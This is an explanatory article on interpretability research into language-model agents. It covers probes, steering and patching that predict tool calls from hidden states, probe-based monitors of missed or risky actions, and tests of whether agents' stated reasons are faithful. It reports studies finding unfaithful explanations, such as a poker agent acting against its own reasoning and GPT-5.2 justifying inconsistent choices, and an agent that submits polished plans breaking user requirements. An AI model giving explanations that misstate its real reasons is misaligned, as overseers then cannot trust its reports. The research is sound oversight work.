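# What happens inside language-model agents before they call a tool or consult memory, and how well their stated reasons match it

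## What happens when an agent calls a tool or looks something up in memory?

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with a program that lets it use tools, such as a web search, a calculator, a company database or a command shell. The model only produces text. When part of that text has the form of a tool call, the program carries out the operation and adds the result to the model's next input.

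People who build or supervise agents often want to know why an agent made a particular call, or why it failed to make one. The agent usually gives reasons, either before the call or when someone asks later. Researchers can also examine the long vectors of numbers that the model computes as it reads a prompt, and can often use them to predict a call before the agent has written anything. They have only recently begun to study how well the stated reasons match what they find in these vectors. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2026 and comes from open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with roughly 4 to 70 billion parameters, because outsiders cannot read the internals of the large commercial systems.

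### One request, from prompt to answer

When a user types "What is the weather in Oslo?", the program adds a prompt scaffold before the model receives the question. The scaffold contains role instructions, a description of each tool, and a template for writing a call. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes scaffolds of several hundred tokens, the words and word pieces that a model reads and writes. Prompts grow much longer as an agent works. In the simulated telecom-support conversations that the same team tested, they reached 15,690 tokens and offered up to 43 tools.

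The model receives only a short description of each tool. Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide for programmers, works through nearly the same request with Paris instead of Oslo. The programmer writes a function with a name, a sentence on what it does and two arguments (a location and a temperature unit). These details go into the prompt, but the code inside the function does not.

The model then generates its response one token at a time. Some models first write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes an answer or action. For example, in a sample response in Anthropic's *Tool use examples*, documentation from 2024, the model first writes that it needs the weather function and that "SF" probably means San Francisco. After any such reasoning, the model opens a tool call with a special token. In Qwen3, an open-weight model family, this token comes first in a call when the reasoning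 mode is off, while a direct answer begins with ordinary text. Gong and colleagues point out that researchers can therefore tell whether the agent will call a tool by checking which first token the model rates most likely.

Next, the model writes the tool's name and its arguments in a structured notation. In this case, the arguments might be the location "Oslo, Norway" and the unit "celsius", although the user mentioned neither Norway nor Celsius. In the Paris version, the model also filled in France and the unit itself.

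At this point the model has only written text; it "never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*). The program extracts the call, runs the function, gets back a number (say 4), appends both the call and the result to the conversation, and runs the model again on the full conversation. The model then writes that it is 4°C in Oslo. If it calls a second tool instead, the program repeats these steps until the model produces a response without a call.

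### Three things that go by the name of memory

The weights, the model's trained parameters, hold what it learned in training, such as that Oslo is the capital of Norway. The prompt holds the current text, such as a remark ten messages earlier that the user flies out on Friday. A memory store holds records outside the model, such as a note from March that the user prefers Fahrenheit. The model can't access that note until something copies it into the prompt.

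Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) base their definition on this separation in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory. They distinguish the store, the portion of it that an agent retrieves at a given step, and the knowledge in the model's weights. They argue that agents need a store because language models are stateless, so nothing carries over from one run to the next unless the program puts it back. In an earlier survey, *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead divide memory into parametric memory (in the weights), token-level memory (explicit units such as text notes, which a person can inspect and edit) and latent memory (in the model's internal states). Their token-level category includes both the prompt and the store. The division by Luo and colleagues is more useful for studying lookups, because a lookup moves a record from the store to the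 prompt.

What triggers a memory lookup depends on the system. Anthropic offers memory as a tool alongside the shell and the text editor, so an agent consults it by writing a call. Other systems fetch records without any call. Some that Hu and colleagues describe retrieve only once, at the start of a task. The program's schedule determines when that happens, so there is no choice inside the model to look for. Classical retrieval-augmented generation searches a fixed collection of documents, whereas an agent's memory store grows out of its own interactions, though Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary has blurred.

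### Where a researcher can read the model

A transformer, the architecture of the models discussed here, passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector for each token, the hidden state. Researchers also speak of the residual stream, because each layer adds its output to the vector and hands the sum to the next layer. After the last layer, an output head converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. *From Recursion to Convolution* (2026) gives the standard formula:

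p(next token) = softmax(W h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, W and b are learned parameters, and softmax rescales the resulting scores so that they add up to one.

If Qwen3 runs without reasoning, the first token after the prompt shows whether it is calling a tool, so the last-layer state at the end of the prompt must already encode that choice, and finding it there is unsurprising. If the model first reasons for three hundred tokens, the next token is only the first word of that reasoning, so a signal of the eventual call at the same position predicts what the model will do hundreds of tokens later.

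Studies of tool calls read the model at four moments.

| Moment | What the model has processed | What is still to come |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last prompt token | Scaffold and request | Reasoning, call, arguments |
| During reasoning | The above and part of the chain of thought | The rest of the reasoning, the call |
| End of reasoning | The whole chain of thought | The call marker, or the first word of an answer |
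| End of the written call | Tool name and arguments as well | Execution and result |

The hidden state at the last prompt token, called the pre-generation state, reflects more than the user's question. An experiment in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) kept each request fixed but deleted the tool it called for from the list of available tools. The model then often named a substitute, which the researchers tried to predict from the state before the deletion and from the state after it. In the 21 cases where only one of the two last-layer predictions was right, the correct one came from the state after the deletion 18 times. The sample is small, but the tool list evidently affects the state.

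Researchers can recover a model's hidden states after it has finished responding. A token's hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so running the saved prompt and response through the model in a single pass reproduces the state at every position. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Therefore I am. I Think* to read the states before the first reasoning token, at points between 5 and 75 per cent of the way through the reasoning, and at its end. For *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), researchers replayed the finished tool calls of 18 models the same way and kept the final token's state at every fifth layer.

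### Probes and their scores

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states. The linear version goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). To build one for tool calls, the researcher runs an agent on many requests, saves the hidden state from one layer at one moment, and labels each state 1 if the agent went on to call a tool and 0 if it did not. The probe that Esakkiraja and colleagues use is a logistic regression:

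p(call) = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The product w · h multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and sums the results, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The probe predicts a call when p is at least 0.5, which happens exactly when w · h is at least zero. This rule divides the space of hidden states with a flat boundary, with predicted calls on one side.

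Esakkiraja and colleagues train a separate probe for every combination of layer and position. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses a single probe that reads all layers at once. That probe also has a different label, which is whether the model needed the tool, regardless of whether it called the tool.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a probe when one outcome is more common than the other. In When2Call, a benchmark of tool-use decisions, about 57 per cent of the test items call for a tool, so a rule that always predicts "call" is right 57 per cent of the time without detecting anything. Most studies instead report the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three requests on which the agent called a tool, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two on which it did not. The call scores higher in five of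 the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The Matthews correlation coefficient grades the probe's yes-or-no predictions, counts both kinds of error, and runs from −1 through 0 (chance) to +1. A probe that ranks cases well can still score low on this measure if its cut-off is badly placed. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same five requests give only 0.17.

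Neither score shows that the model uses what the probe found. An outdoor thermometer can predict quite well whether a house's heating is on without being connected to the boiler. Belinkov (2021) reviewed the method's shortcomings in *Probing Classifiers*, well before anyone applied it to agents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the wider field, repeats the warning that information a probe can decode may play no part in the model's decision.

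### Steering and patching

To test whether the hidden state causes a behaviour, researchers change the state and observe what the agent does. Steering does this by adding a chosen vector to the hidden state during a run. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), the vector is the difference between the activations of two prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. For tool calls, Esakkiraja and colleagues average the pre-generation states of requests that led to a call and subtract the average for requests that did not, which gives a vector v. They then replace the hidden state h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. A positive α should push the agent towards calling and a negative one away from it. They measure the flip rate, the share of held-out requests on which the agent's action changes.

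A flipped decision is informative only when compared with a control. If a random vector of the same length flips just as many decisions, the flips reflect a general disturbance to the model rather than the specific direction being tested. Even if the tested direction flips more decisions than the control, a strong push may move the hidden state somewhere that ordinary prompts never take it. In that case, the experiment shows that the direction can change the behaviour, but not how much it does so in normal use.

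Activation patching avoids made-up vectors by overwriting activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, gives an example in which a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model is then run on the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher swaps in the Eiffel Tower state at one layer and one position. If the output moves towards "Paris", that state was enough to carry the difference between the prompts in this context. If it stays at "Rome", the relevant information is elsewhere, and the researcher tries another layer or position. Gong and colleagues apply the same procedure to pairs of matched prompts, only one of which leads to a tool call, and count how often the swap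 makes the call marker the model's top prediction.

### Stated reasons, and what would make them faithful

An agent can explain a tool call before making it, in the same message, or afterwards. A chain of thought comes before the call and can at least influence what follows, because the model generates every token from the text so far. An explanation may also accompany the call in the same message. In Google Cloud's *開放式模型的函式呼叫*, a guide to function calling with open models, an agent says it will check the temperatures in Boston and New Delhi, and the weather call follows. An agent may also explain the call later, in answer to a question such as "Why did you look that up?" By then the call is already in the prompt, and the model could compose a sensible reason from the transcript alone, as any other reader could.

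Comparing what an agent says with what it does can be misleading. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had agents play poker and tested separately whether the stated decision followed from the reasoning and whether the action followed from the stated decision. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a parser that extracted the decision from free text found a mismatch with the action in 26.4 per cent of the cases it could read. The figure fell to 0.7 per cent when the agent had to put its decision on a labelled line, because the free text mentioned several options and the parser often picked the wrong one. The link between reasoning and decision was weaker. In one logged hand, the agent estimated its chance of winning at 42 per cent, restated a rule under which it should raise, and then only matched the bet.

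Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason names what produced the action. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the reason sounds to people. They argue that human raters can judge only plausibility, because a rater who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also want faithfulness measured on a graded scale, because every explanation simplifies and will therefore be wrong on some input.

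If the Oslo agent writes, "I have no live weather data, so I will use the weather tool," and a probe had already detected the coming call, the match between statement and signal could mean several things. The statement may name a real cause, in which case the lack of live data produced the call, and the scaffold and the word "weather" together would not have produced it without that lack. Researchers can test this with steering, patching or changes to the prompt.

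The statement presents a lack of live data first and a decision second, and that order may also be right. If the probe predicted the decision with near certainty at the last prompt token, the decision began before the written deliberation. The stated reason could still be correct, because the model may have registered the lack of live data while it read the prompt and put it into words afterwards.

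Or the statement may predict what the agent would do if the stated reason fell away. Put today's Oslo temperature into the prompt, and an agent that called for want of live data should now answer directly. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this idea into a score. An observer model sees another model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a slightly different one, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

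(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 70 to 79 per cent would score 0.3. Scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across 18 models and 7,000 question pairs. The questions covered subjects such as heart disease and income, but not tool calls. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle against taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

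An explanation can improve predictions without naming the true cause, because it may name something that usually accompanies that cause. Another kind of test changes the explanation but not the question. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), a model rewrites its own explanation to support a different answer, then answers the question again with the new explanation in its prompt. The original explanation counts as faithful if the answer changes. This tests whether the model follows a reason placed in its prompt, which is weaker than showing that the reason produced the first answer.

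Such tests can contradict each other without any error in the measurement. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace the conflicts to choices that the general definition leaves open, among them what claim the explanation contains and which comparisons are relevant to it. They study explanations that highlight parts of the input. For example, an explanation might highlight "weather" in the request "What is the weather in Oslo, and the temperature?" One test is to keep only the highlighted word and check whether the agent still calls the tool. Another is to delete the word and check whether the agent stops calling it. If either "weather" or "temperature" alone is enough to trigger the call, the explanation passes the first test and fails the second.

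## Can a tool call be predicted before the agent writes anything?

For single requests, a tool call can usually be predicted before the agent writes anything. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained probes on the pre-generation states of two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before the model had written any of its hundreds of tokens of reasoning, the probes could usually predict whether it would call a tool. The evidence is more limited for agents that work through many steps, and some of it concerns what the agent should do next rather than what it will do.

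### Single requests

The requests came from two public benchmarks. When2Call (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests whether a model avoids inappropriate tool calls. Some of its requests suit one of the listed tools. Others leave out a detail that the tool requires, so the model should ask for it. For others, no listed tool can do the job, and the model should say so. The broader Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) mostly scores whether a model writes the correct call, but it also includes cases where the model should make no call.

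In one example, a user asks for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the available tools include a search for hairdressers by city. The model reasons for five sentences and then calls the search. The probe puts the probability of a call at 0.9992. The probe is trained on what the model did, even when the benchmark would count that as a mistake.

Esakkiraja and colleagues scored their probes by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the requests into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. Every score therefore comes from requests the probe was not trained on.

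Before the first reasoning token, probes predicted tool calls with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The best probes used middle or later layers.

Models also show early signals of this kind when they answer ordinary questions, not just when they call tools. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso probed the last token before the chain of thought and concluded that instruction-tuned models often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning.

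### Why the signal weakens and then returns

Probes that read the model's state 5 to 10 per cent of the way through the reasoning do worse than probes that read it before the reasoning starts. This seems odd, because by then the model has processed the whole prompt and some reasoning as well. Performance recovers by the end of the reasoning. The same dip appears on both benchmarks, and in a supplementary test of a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, at medium and high reasoning effort.

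In the runs without steering, the reasoning averaged between about 310 and 720 tokens, depending on the model and the set of requests, so the dip at 5 per cent falls about 15 to 35 tokens in. At that stage the model is typically still restating the request, in a sentence that begins "The user is asking for".

The dip may therefore have more to do with the token position than with the decision. The last prompt token normally marks the start of the model's turn, so it is the same in every run, and most of the difference between two pre-generation states comes from the request and the tool list. Twenty tokens later, each run has reached a different word, and the hidden state has to help predict the next one. The coming call could well be harder to detect there with a linear probe, even if the model has lost nothing. Attention lets each position draw on earlier ones, so the model can still use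 what it computed at the end of the prompt.

Alternatively, the model may really reopen the choice when it starts to reason. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) offers loosely related evidence from 500 runs of coding agents. It tracks the entropy of the next token, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible words. Entropy is high while the agent reasons and drops sharply when it starts writing the action. This fits either explanation, because a model can be unsure how to phrase a sentence while being quite sure what it will do.

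A better test would stop the reasoning 5 per cent of the way through and make the model choose an action immediately. If these choices matched the eventual action as often as choices forced at the end of the prompt, the dip would reflect a limitation of the probe rather than a change in the model's choice.

### What the disagreement leaves for the reasoning

Esakkiraja and colleagues also compared each early prediction with that of the probe at the end of the reasoning. For Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, the two agreed on more than 80 per cent of requests. Two unrelated predictors that each predicted a call 57 per cent of the time, the share of When2Call items that require one, would agree on about 51 per cent of requests by chance (0.57² + 0.43²). The observed agreement is well above that, but the reasoning may still have changed the prediction on the remaining requests.

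Reasoning probably changed some of the decisions in the remaining fifth. The rest will be probe error, especially on requests where the predicted probability is close to 0.5 and a small shift moves it across the cut-off. The probe could also predict a decision correctly even if the model made it only while reasoning. For example, if requests to multiply two large numbers nearly always ended in a call to the calculator, a probe could learn to recognise such requests and predict the call from that alone.

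Early agreement was lower for GPT-OSS-20B at both levels of reasoning effort, but agreement rose later in the reasoning. That model may make more of the choice during its reasoning, or its early states may be harder to read. The team used steering to test separately whether the early signal drives the call.

### From single requests to long runs

An agent in the middle of a task has earlier calls and results in its prompt, and it has to decide again at every step. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built probes for this situation with GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, using multi-step tool-use records from NVIDIA's Nemotron collection. They cut each record just before a step and gave the model everything up to that point, so the input did not include the model's output for that step. They then averaged the hidden states of the last 32 tokens.

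The label is 1 if the next action in the dataset's reference record is a tool call, and 0 otherwise. The model under study did not choose that action. Tatsat and Shater call the label "tool need", but it differs from tool necessity in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, where necessity depends on whether the particular model would fail without the tool.

They wanted a monitor whose warnings a bank's auditors could inspect (both work at Barclays), so they did not feed the hidden state straight into the probe. They first passed it through a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

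z = φ(W h + b)

Here h is the averaged hidden state, W and b are the autoencoder's learned parameters, and φ is a nonlinear function. Researchers can label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. A logistic probe then takes selected features as input, 200 for GPT-OSS and 2,000 for Gemma.

The table shows the share of steps on which each probe matched the reference label. The last column, calculated from the published counts and error rates, shows the score a rule would get by always predicting a tool call.

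| Test | Model | Sparse-feature probe | Raw-state probe | Always "tool" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron, held-out steps | GPT-OSS 20B | 75.3% | 81.8% | about 52% |
| Nemotron, held-out steps | Gemma 3 27B | 71.4% | 81.0% | about 51% |
| BFCL, no retraining | GPT-OSS 20B | 87.7% | 84.7% | about 88% |
| BFCL, no retraining | Gemma 3 27B | 77.7% | 81.9% | about 88% |

Nemotron's hidden state clearly carries a signal about upcoming tool calls. Sparse features score 6 to 10 percentage points lower than a probe on the raw hidden state, a loss Tatsat and Shater accept because the features can be inspected. Neither score is directly comparable with the single-request results, because accuracy and AUROC are different measures and the labels also differ. The apparently weaker results here therefore don't show that tool calls are harder to predict in long runs.

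The probe's 87.7 per cent on BFCL is much weaker evidence that it still works on a new benchmark than Tatsat and Shater suggest. On these tasks, GPT-OSS missed 10.8 per cent of the calls it should have made, called a tool on 56.3 per cent of the steps that needed none, and matched the benchmark on 83.6 per cent of steps overall. Together, these figures imply that roughly 12 per cent of the steps needed no tool, and Gemma's error rates imply the same share. Always predicting a call would therefore be right about 88 per cent of the time, and no probe in the table beats that. The probes may still rank the steps well but have a badly placed cut-off.

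### What the monitor picks up

Tatsat and Shater also compared the probe with what GPT-OSS did in 760 held-out Nemotron episodes. The model's main weakness was failing to call a tool when it needed one, which happened on 34.2 per cent of the steps that required a call. It made an unnecessary call on 7.7 per cent of the other steps. When it did call, it named the right tool 90.8 per cent of the time.

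The probe had indicated a need for a tool in about 258 of the 343 cases (75 per cent) where GPT-OSS failed to make a needed call. In the main test, it caught 760 of the 1,027 steps that needed a tool (74 per cent). These are separate evaluations, so the comparison is rough, but the probe seems to do equally well whether or not GPT-OSS goes on to make the call. If it were detecting the model's upcoming choice, it should have given low scores to the steps where no call followed. It apparently detects what the conversation requires, so it is useful for spotting omissions but a poor predictor of what the agent will do. It also raised a false alert on 225 of the 966 test steps that needed no tool.

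In one financial conversation, the probe's score was 0.881 when the user asked for Tesla's income statement and 0.202 at the next step of the same exchange. It was 0.846 when the user asked for upcoming stock-market listings, then fell to 0.252. The subject was finance throughout, so the probe was evidently not reacting to that alone. But the score was only 0.021 and 0.060 at the steps where the user wanted figures on Emerson and IBM.

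A second probe estimates whether the next tool action carries low, medium or high risk. The labels come from keywords, so a search counts as low, writing a file as medium and sending an email as high. The probe's accuracy for GPT-OSS is 90.3 per cent, but 876 of the 987 test cases were low risk, so always predicting "low" would score 88.8 per cent. More usefully, the probe identified 49 of the 69 high-risk actions.

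Of the 20 most informative features for GPT-OSS, 13 were in layer 23, the last of the six layers that the study monitored. The top five have labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", which sound more like descriptions of the text than of a decision to act. Setting the top ten features to zero reversed the probe's prediction on four of ten steps, but for Gemma, zeroing even the top 200 reversed only one in ten. As Tatsat and Shater acknowledge, this intervention gives no evidence about what makes the model call a tool, because it changed only the probe's input and not the model.

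### Predicting the agent's own next action

When an agent acts without reasoning first, the end of the prompt is a good place to look for signs of its next tool call. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports patching experiments on multi-turn runs of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, in which the prompt ended with an empty reasoning block and a cue for a shell command. At the last prompt token, patching a single direction in the hidden state produced most of the effect that swapping the whole state had on the probability of a particular command. This is close to what one would expect, because the model had to write the command next.

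The answer changes when the agent reasons before acting. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, the same model as in the supplement on single requests, navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. At every step the agent saw the whole grid, reasoned, and chose one of four directions. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at 98,310 points across 1,276 decisions and forced a choice each time.

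The direction the agent eventually took had an average probability of 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 over the last quarter. An even spread across the directions would give 0.25. The preferred direction changed six times on average before it settled, and the median settling point was 49 per cent of the way through. Okcu and colleagues used hidden states to estimate how much the agent valued each possible position, and predicted its moves from those values. These predictions also improved with reasoning, from 29.2 per cent correct using states from before it to 45.2 per cent using states from after it.

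These numbers are consistent with the strong early signal for tool calls. A forced choice shows what the model would do if it had to stop reasoning at that point, while a probe can pick up anything that predicts its final choice. The tasks also differ. A request for the weather makes the need for a weather tool fairly obvious, but the model has to work out a route around a wall, and gpt-oss-20b seems to do much of that work in its reasoning. Even so, about half of the reasoning came after the choice had settled. In 753 decisions the model stated a firm choice at some point in the text, and in nearly all of them the forced choice had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

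In longer tasks, an agent also has to decide when to stop calling tools and submit its answer. In *Polished but Unresolved*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied travel planning with Qwen3-14B, which often submitted neat plans that broke some of the user's requirements. They trained a probe to distinguish these premature submissions from sound ones and from steps where the agent kept working, and it reached an AUROC of 0.916 on 160 test cases. The probe reads the first token of the new action, slightly later than a pre-generation probe, so that token might already reveal whether the agent is submitting. But the AUROC was still 0.890 when the probe only had to distinguish premature submissions from sound ones, which take the same form. The labels were based on quality scores from another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so any errors in those scores also affect the probe.

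The signal also responded to late changes in the prompt. When Chen and colleagues added a summary of the requirements still open, the average probe score at risky steps fell from 0.62 to 0.34, and the agent made another tool call at 70 per cent of those steps, up from 28 per cent.

In long runs, unlike single requests, a probe can do well by recognising the task or counting the steps, because hard tasks tend to produce longer runs and more failures. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) probes agents after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns for signs that a run will fail. To guard against this problem, it puts all runs of a task in the same fold, so no task appears in both training and testing, and compares each probe with a baseline that uses only the position in the text and the number of turns.

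A reading of an agent's hidden states may not stay useful for long either. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) measures the trace that a written plan leaves in those states in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Across 80 tasks, the trace shrank by a factor of 4.1 between the first action after the plan and the second. The agent can still consult the plan while its text stays in the prompt, but anyone predicting its actions from hidden states would do better to take a new reading before each one.

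## Does a probe read a decision, or only the wording of the request?

A probe can predict tool calls well without detecting a decision. When a user asks for the weather in Oslo, the hidden state at the end of the prompt reflects the topic of the request, and weather requests usually lead to a call. The state might also contain the model's estimate that it can't answer without a tool, or a decision already made to call one. On a benchmark where weather requests need the weather tool and the model calls it, a probe that detects the topic, the estimate or the decision will score well.

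To tell whether a probe reads the model's decision or the request's wording, researchers need cases where the two diverge. The table shows what should happen to a probe's score for "call" in three such cases.

| Case | Probe detects wording | Probe detects estimated need | Probe detects commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same request, weather tool missing from the list | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
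| Same request, current Oslo temperature added to the prompt | Stays high | Falls | Falls if the model will answer directly |
| Model needs the tool but answers without it | High | High, unless the model misjudged the need | Low |

Tatsat and Shater's monitor flagged most of the needed calls that GPT-OSS failed to make, so it was detecting the need for a tool rather than a commitment to call one. A probe for need may only be detecting difficulty, because hard tasks need tools more often.

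### Predicting from the words alone

The simplest check is to train a second classifier on the text of the request, with no access to the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it outperforms both this text classifier and always guessing the most common class. Its text classifier is a logistic regression on counts of words and word pairs, with more weight given to those that appear in few requests (TF-IDF).

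A more common control is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels, which shows what it would score if there were nothing to find. This doesn't rule out that the probe is reading only the wording. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) probes a model for the emotion in a description. Its best probe scored 63.6 per cent, compared with 10.6 per cent for the probe with shuffled labels and 10 per cent for chance. Word counts alone scored 54.6 per cent, so the hidden state accounted for only 9 of the 53 points between the best probe and the shuffled one. The difference was also small for toxic language, where word counts reached an AUROC of 0.904 and the method based on hidden states in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reached 0.952.

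For tools, the most direct comparison comes from *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. The researchers averaged a model's hidden states over a few example requests for each tool, then assigned each new request to the tool with the most similar average. They compared this method with BGE-small, a sentence encoder that turns the request into a vector without using the tool list or anything from the model under study. On BFCL, the encoder identified the right tool for 81 per cent of requests, while hidden states from seven models did so for between 53 and 82 per cent. On MetaTool, where each request comes with ten similar tools, the encoder scored 75 per cent and three instruction-tuned models scored between 43 and 77 per cent.

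Some of those seven models had not gone through instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. These base models named the correct tool in only 2 to 10 per cent of their responses, but the researchers could identify it from the models' hidden states 61 to 82 per cent of the time. A model that hardly ever produces the right call can't have decided on it, so much of this signal must be about the request. The instruction-tuned models wrote the correct tool name on 90 to 95 per cent of BFCL requests, much more often than the researchers could recover it from those models' hidden states.

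These tests concern which tool a request needs, not whether the model will call one. Every request had a correct tool, so making no call was never the right answer. The same comparison would be easy to run on the probes of Esakkiraja and colleagues. It could matter a good deal there, because When2Call includes prompts with an empty tool list, and even a classifier that only counts words could learn that these seldom lead to a call.

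### Where hidden states beat the text

Hidden states sometimes contain more than a simple text classifier can find. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for what a request requires. They labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world, such as a booking. On 920 test requests, the probes got all three labels right 92.5 to 94.8 per cent of the time. Three text baselines, including the sentence encoder E5, scored 83.3 to 86.0 per cent.

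Choo and colleagues then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", gives the number of cables it lists, and asks for that number. The title suggests a live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. On this set the baselines fell to 35.9–38.6 per cent and the probes to 58.2–62.3 per cent. The probes still scored clearly higher, but the size of their drop suggests that wording had helped them in the main test too.

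The probe's lead was also uneven. For Llama 3.1 8B, the percentages imply that the probe got 71 of the 73 misleading requests about changing the world right, against 58 for the best baseline. On the 77 about outside information, the label closest to needing a search, the probe got 56 right and the best baseline 50, a lead too small to conclude much from. These models also had no tools to call, so the experiment can't show whether the probe reads an estimate that a tool is needed or a decision to use one.

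No text baseline, however strong, can show on its own whether a probe reads a decision or only the wording of the request. The model computes its pre-generation state from the prompt, so that state contains no information that isn't also in the prompt, and a good enough text classifier could match any pre-generation probe. A probe that beats word counts shows that the model has computed something they miss. If a sentence encoder matches the probe, the probe's score is not evidence of a decision, though the model may still have made one.

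### The same request with different tools

A better way to control for wording is to keep the request the same and change something else. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* did this by deleting a tool. Its three models named a substitute in 35 of 45 cases. The last-layer state after the deletion predicted the substitute in 22 of those 35 cases, and the state before the deletion predicted it in 7. In 21 cases only one of the two states predicted correctly, and in 18 of them it was the state after the deletion. At an earlier layer, the same was true in 10 of 12 such cases.

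A sentence encoder that sees only the request would give the same prediction before and after the deletion, so this result can't come from the request's wording. But it doesn't show that the model has committed to a tool, because a model that had matched the request against the available tools without yet choosing one could produce the same pattern.

The same study trained probes on airline customer-service conversations, so that all the tools belonged to one topic. Using the model's hidden states just before it wrote a tool name, the probes predicted with 61 to 89 per cent accuracy which of five to nine tools it would name. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 8 to 25 per cent, and those given random noise instead of hidden states scored 18 to 42 per cent. The researchers estimate that always guessing the most common tool would have scored at most 57 per cent.

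They also replaced the tool names with meaningless labels (act_A to act_N), then reassigned the labels so that every tool's label changed. Probes trained under one assignment worked just as well under the other, so they were not relying on the names. But passengers use different words to ask for a cancellation than for a seat change, and neither shuffled labels nor noise can show how much of the probes' accuracy comes from that difference.

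### When the dataset gives away the answer

In tests of whether a model will call a tool at all, a probe may also be detecting which dataset a prompt came from. Esakkiraja and colleagues built their second benchmark from two parts of BFCL, Simple, in which every request suits the available tool, and Irrelevance, in which none does. If the two parts also differ in length, style or the number of tools listed, those differences could be enough for a probe to predict whether the model will make a call.

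Suppose the two parts are the same size and the model behaves as intended on 95 per cent of each. A probe that detects only which part a prompt came from would then be right 95 per cent of the time, with an AUROC of 0.95. It would score about the same as the published results without using any information about a decision.

This flaw is possible but not demonstrated. The parts are meant to differ in whether the tool fits the request, which the model has to notice and a probe may legitimately detect. Scoring the probe within each part is one way to check. If it can identify the few Irrelevance requests on which the model wrongly made a call, it must be detecting more than the request's source.

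Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found this problem when they studied how Qwen3-8B decides whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. The cases that called for speaking came from constructed scenarios, while many of the silent ones came from ordinary background dialogue. On the mixed data, probes seemed to detect the decision before the model had reasoned. When tested within one type of scenario at a time, these early probes did only slightly better than a text classifier.

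Another check is to train a probe on one dataset and test it on another. For tool calls, one could train on When2Call and test on BFCL, or the reverse, since artefacts of one benchmark are unlikely to help on the other. The test set still needs a sensible baseline. Tatsat and Shater's probes appeared to transfer to BFCL, but did no better than always predicting a call.

A probe's failure to transfer is harder to interpret. Mendi and Bent found that a probe trained on three-line excerpts performed near chance on full conversations, but the main pattern returned when they trained new probes on full conversations. The information was present in both formats, but along different directions in the hidden state.

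### What the probe learns for itself

A probe also learns from its training data, so some of its success may have little to do with the model. In Choo and colleagues' experiment, the probes beat the models' written classifications of the same requests by 25 to 38 percentage points. But the probes had learned the labels from 1,600 examples, while the models had only four in the prompt.

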